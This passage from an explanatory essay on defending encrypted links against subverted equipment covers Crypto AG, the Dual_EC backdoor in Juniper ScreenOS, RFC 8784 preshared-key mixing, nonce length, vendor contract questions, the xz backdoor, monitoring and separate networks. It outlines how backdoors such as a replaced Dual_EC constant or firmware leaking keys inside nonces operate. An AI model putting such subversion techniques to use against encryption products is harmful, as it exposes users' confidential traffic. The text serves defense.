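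Companies with different names can also sell equipment with a common origin. In 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur bought Crypto AG's product portfolio for a new company, Crypto International, and three former board members took over the Swiss business, which became CyOne. Crypto Museum considers it possible that the Swedish buyer didn't know about the CIA's involvement, and the museum's history contains no evidence that either new company sold rigged equipment. But a customer who bought one encryptor from each would have had to ask whether the two designs were independent.

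### A secret mixed into the handshake

VPN gateways offer a cheaper defense against predictable keys. The attack on ScreenOS works by giving the eavesdropper the Diffie–Hellman secret. In IKEv2, the current version of the handshake, both gateways start their key derivation with

$$\text{SKEYSEED} = \text{prf}(N_i \,|\, N_r,\; g^{ir}).$$

Here prf is a keyed scrambling function, $N_i$ and $N_r$ are the two nonces, and $g^{ir}$ is the Diffie–Hellman secret. The gateways derive several keys from this value, including $SK_d$, which they use to derive the keys for the IPsec traffic. The eavesdropper has every input, so he can compute $SK_d$ too.

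A standard of June 2020, RFC 8784, adds one step. Fluhrer, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Mixing Preshared Keys in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)*, have the operator install an additional secret, the PPK, on both gateways in advance. The gateways compute the old value, now called $SK_d'$, and then

$$SK_d = \text{prf}^+(\text{PPK},\; SK_d'),$$

where prf⁺ repeats prf until the output is long enough. The eavesdropper can still compute $SK_d'$, but without the PPK he cannot get from there to the traffic keys. The standard's purpose is protection from quantum computers, which could calculate the Diffie–Hellman secret from the public values. Someone who holds $d$ learns the same secret in a different way, so the added step stops him as well.

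The ordinary preshared key in IKEv2 does not help, because the gateways use it only to authenticate each other. The older IKEv1 also mixed it into the session keys. Checkoway and colleagues put their own Q on a real Juniper device, set up one gateway for IKEv2 and two for IKEv1, recorded a connection to each and decrypted all three. They explain that a strong preshared key would have kept an IKEv1 connection secure, but an IKEv2 connection was readable however the gateways authenticated each other. A ScreenOS customer with a strong preshared key would therefore have lost protection by moving from IKEv1 to IKEv2. RFC 8784 came too late to help such a customer, four years after Juniper had agreed to remove Dual_EC.

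The PPK has to be random, because an eavesdropper who has the Diffie–Hellman secret can test guesses on his own computers for as long as he likes. Eight random lowercase letters allow about $2 \times 10^{11}$ possibilities, which he can exhaust in three and a half minutes at a billion guesses per second. Fluhrer and colleagues recommend at least 256 bits of randomness, though 128 would be enough against someone without a quantum computer.

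The gateway should not generate the PPK itself, because the operator distrusts its random-number generator. The NSA's annex on symmetric keys permits preshared keys for protecting classified traffic against quantum computers. The NSA revised the annex in March 2026, along with the package for connecting sites. The revision updates the random-number requirement for the system that generates the keys and adds criteria for approving such systems.

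Under RFC 8784, the eavesdropper can still read the first handshake connection, including the identities of the two ends and the description of the traffic they will protect. In November 2025, another standard, Smyslov's *Mixing Preshared Keys in the IKE_INTERMEDIATE and CREATE_CHILD_SA Exchanges*, closed this gap by mixing in the PPK earlier. It also lets the gateways adopt a fresh PPK without starting over. The main disadvantage Smyslov names is an extra round trip during setup, which takes about 10 milliseconds between sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

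Each pair of sites needs its own PPK, so 10 fully connected sites need 45 and 100 sites need 4,950. Fluhrer and colleagues advise against sharing one PPK across a group, because stealing that one key would remove the protection from every link. A company with a handful of data centers would have little trouble managing 45 keys.

During an upgrade, administrators normally make the PPK optional so that old and new gateways can still connect. If they leave it optional, a mistyped identifier may cause the gateways to connect without it, and an attacker who can alter traffic and forge signatures can force them to do so. Administrators should make the PPK mandatory as soon as every gateway has one, and until then log any connection that doesn't use it.

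None of this would have helped Crypto AG's customers, who already delivered strong secret keys by courier. Their weakness was the cipher. The PPK also doesn't protect against every subverted gateway, because the gateway has to store it. An agency that writes the firmware could make it encrypt the PPK with the agency's key and send it out disguised as a nonce. Replacing Q, as the intruder did, would not have been enough to do this.

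### The operator's own randomness

With Dual_EC, the timing of new randomness matters more than its quality, because the next nonce reveals even a well-seeded state. To stop the attack, the generator would have had to take in at least 128 fresh unpredictable bits after producing the nonce and before producing the private number.

A cleaner method combines the two sources at the end. If the device produces $R$ and the operator supplies $U$, the private number is their bitwise XOR, $K = R \oplus U$. When $U$ is random, secret and independent of $R$, $K$ is just as random, even if the eavesdropper knows every bit of $R$. The method fails if malicious firmware receives $U$ before it chooses $R$. The firmware can then set $R = U \oplus C$, where $C$ is a number the eavesdropper knows, so that $K = C$.

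It is therefore safest to do the combination outside the vendor's device, but closed gateways rarely let the customer supply a private number. The PPK gets around this because it is in effect the operator's own randomness. Two gateways derive the same traffic keys only if both use it, so each can detect if the other leaves it out. This check is more useful if the gateways come from different makers.

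Vendors could also, with little extra effort, use separate generators for nonces and keys, as Checkoway and colleagues suggest. If Juniper had seeded two generators independently, the nonce would have exposed the state of one, while the private numbers came from the other. This would have worked even if both had been Dual_EC with the intruder's Q, because an eavesdropper never sees raw output from the generator that makes the keys.

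The other precaution is a shorter nonce. IKE allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes, and a scan cited by Checkoway and colleagues found that most servers used 20. The researchers know of no cryptographic benefit from a longer one. A 20-byte nonce would have left 12 bytes of the generator's block unknown, or $2^{96}$ possible completions, too many to search. A customer can check the length with one packet capture. The researchers caution that short nonces cannot prevent every leak, but firmware that has to spread a secret over many messages needs more code, which is harder to hide.

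### Questions to ask before buying

A customer cannot make most of these changes to a closed product, but a large one can make them conditions of sale. The two cases suggest five subjects for the contract:

- **Ownership.** The vendor names the people who ultimately own and control it and reports any change. A customer should treat bearer shares or a holding that nobody will explain as a reason not to buy.
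- **The algorithm.** The vendor states who designed it, who asked for it and which outsiders advised on it. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola list an NSA cryptographer and a CIA officer alongside three people from Crypto AG. The two Americans represented a cover company called Intercom Associates, so the buyer also needs to ask whom each adviser works for.
- **The constants.** The vendor supplies the published string from which it derived each constant and the procedure for repeating the calculation.
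- **The firmware.** The vendor signs each release and lets an independent party rebuild it from the source. The device refuses anything unsigned.
- **Intrusions.** The vendor tells customers promptly about any theft of source code or access to its build systems, even if it has found no harmful change.

The last condition might have made the most difference at Juniper. Bloomberg's sources date the source code theft to 2012, and a customer who had heard about it could have asked for a list of every cryptographic constant changed since then.

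Dishonest vendors will lie, and even their honest employees may not know the truth. Swiss federal police questioned Crypto AG's board and examined its machines in the 1990s but found no evidence of subversion. Written answers are still useful because a false one gives the customer a legal claim, and a refusal to say who chose a constant is a good reason to consider another vendor. Small customers have less leverage and will mostly have to rely on what larger ones obtain.

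### Open-source gateways and closed appliances

An operator with an open-source gateway does not need to ask for most of this. The operator can read the code, replace the random number generator, shorten the nonces and compile the result. Every change also has a public date and an author's name, even if the name is false, whereas outsiders had to reconstruct the history of ScreenOS from dozens of firmware files.

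Closed appliances also have advantages. Some encrypt at 400 Gb/s in dedicated chips, a speed that software on an ordinary server may not reach. Their makers offer certification, tamper-resistant cases and round-the-clock support. An operator that assembles its own gateway can make mistakes that a competent vendor would not, and it has to employ enough specialists to install security fixes quickly.

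The xz backdoor of 2024 shows that open-source development guarantees little by itself. xz is a compression library found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for about two years, became one of its maintainers and then released two versions with a hidden backdoor. On some systems the SSH login service loaded the library, and the backdoor, a NOBUS design like Dual_EC, would have let whoever held a matching private key run commands there without a valid login.

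Part of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release. Someone reading the ordinary source code would probably have missed it, but comparing the package with the repository would have shown a difference.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. The first affected version was then about five weeks old and had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. The new Q in ScreenOS lasted more than three years. Much of the difference was luck, since the new Q did not slow anything down and a better-written backdoor would not have slowed SSH logins. But openness helped once Freund was suspicious, because he could trace the delay to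 its cause and publish his findings, while the customer of a closed appliance might have just reported the delay to the vendor.

Open code is therefore the better choice where the operator has the staff to build it from source and check what changes. Without that staff, the operator has to trust strangers who contribute to the code instead of a vendor. It often makes sense to use both, encrypting the data first with open-source software and again with a fast closed appliance, provided the two do not depend on the same library.

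### What monitoring can detect

No sensor on the operator's network can detect passive decryption, because the encryptor sends the same packets whether or not anyone can read them. A sensitive optical monitor may detect a new tap on the line, but not a tap that was there from the start at a telephone company's exchange.

Monitoring is much better at catching break-ins, and encryptors between fixed sites are unusually easy to watch. Such a gateway should exchange traffic with its partner, a time server and a few administrators' machines. Almost anything else deserves an alarm:

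- A connection to an unfamiliar address may be an implant calling home, as in the NSA's shipment operations.
- An administrator login that matches no planned work may be someone using a hidden password, as on ScreenOS.
- A gap in the logs may mean that an intruder has switched them off, as one of the backdoors on Juniper's routers could.

The monitoring equipment should come from a different manufacturer and sit outside the gateway, and logs should go immediately to a separate server, because an intruder with full control of a device can falsify what it reports. The NSA's Continuous Monitoring Annex, which covers sites with two nested tunnels, now includes requirements for a dedicated outer VPN. None of these checks on network traffic would detect an implant that transmits by radio, such as FIREWALK.

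### A physically separate network

Some operators may prefer to take their most valuable systems off shared networks. With no path from the internet, an outsider cannot try a hidden password or exploit a flaw in the VPN's web service, and an ordinary implant cannot contact the attacker. An insider, a technician's laptop or an infected update can still compromise these systems.

Separation protects less against eavesdropping than the term suggests. A private network between two cities usually runs through fiber that crosses land the operator does not control, where a state can tap it. If the encryptors at the ends have a ScreenOS-style weakness, the traffic is as readable there as on the internet. Far fewer people can record it, but those who can are the most likely to hold a trapdoor secret.

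Carrying the data on disks removes the need for a line. A courier who takes one 20-terabyte disk on a two-hour drive delivers the equivalent of 22 Gb/s, and ten disks raise that to 220 Gb/s. That is fast enough for moving finished models, but disks are useless for training one model across two sites because the accelerators would wait two hours for each exchange.

The courier can lose the disks, so the data on them also needs encryption, but a self-encrypting drive is another closed device from a vendor. The March 2026 version of the NSA's data-at-rest package includes a design that pairs two full-disk encryption programs. The operator can choose both programs and generate the keys, so the drive's maker cannot read the data.
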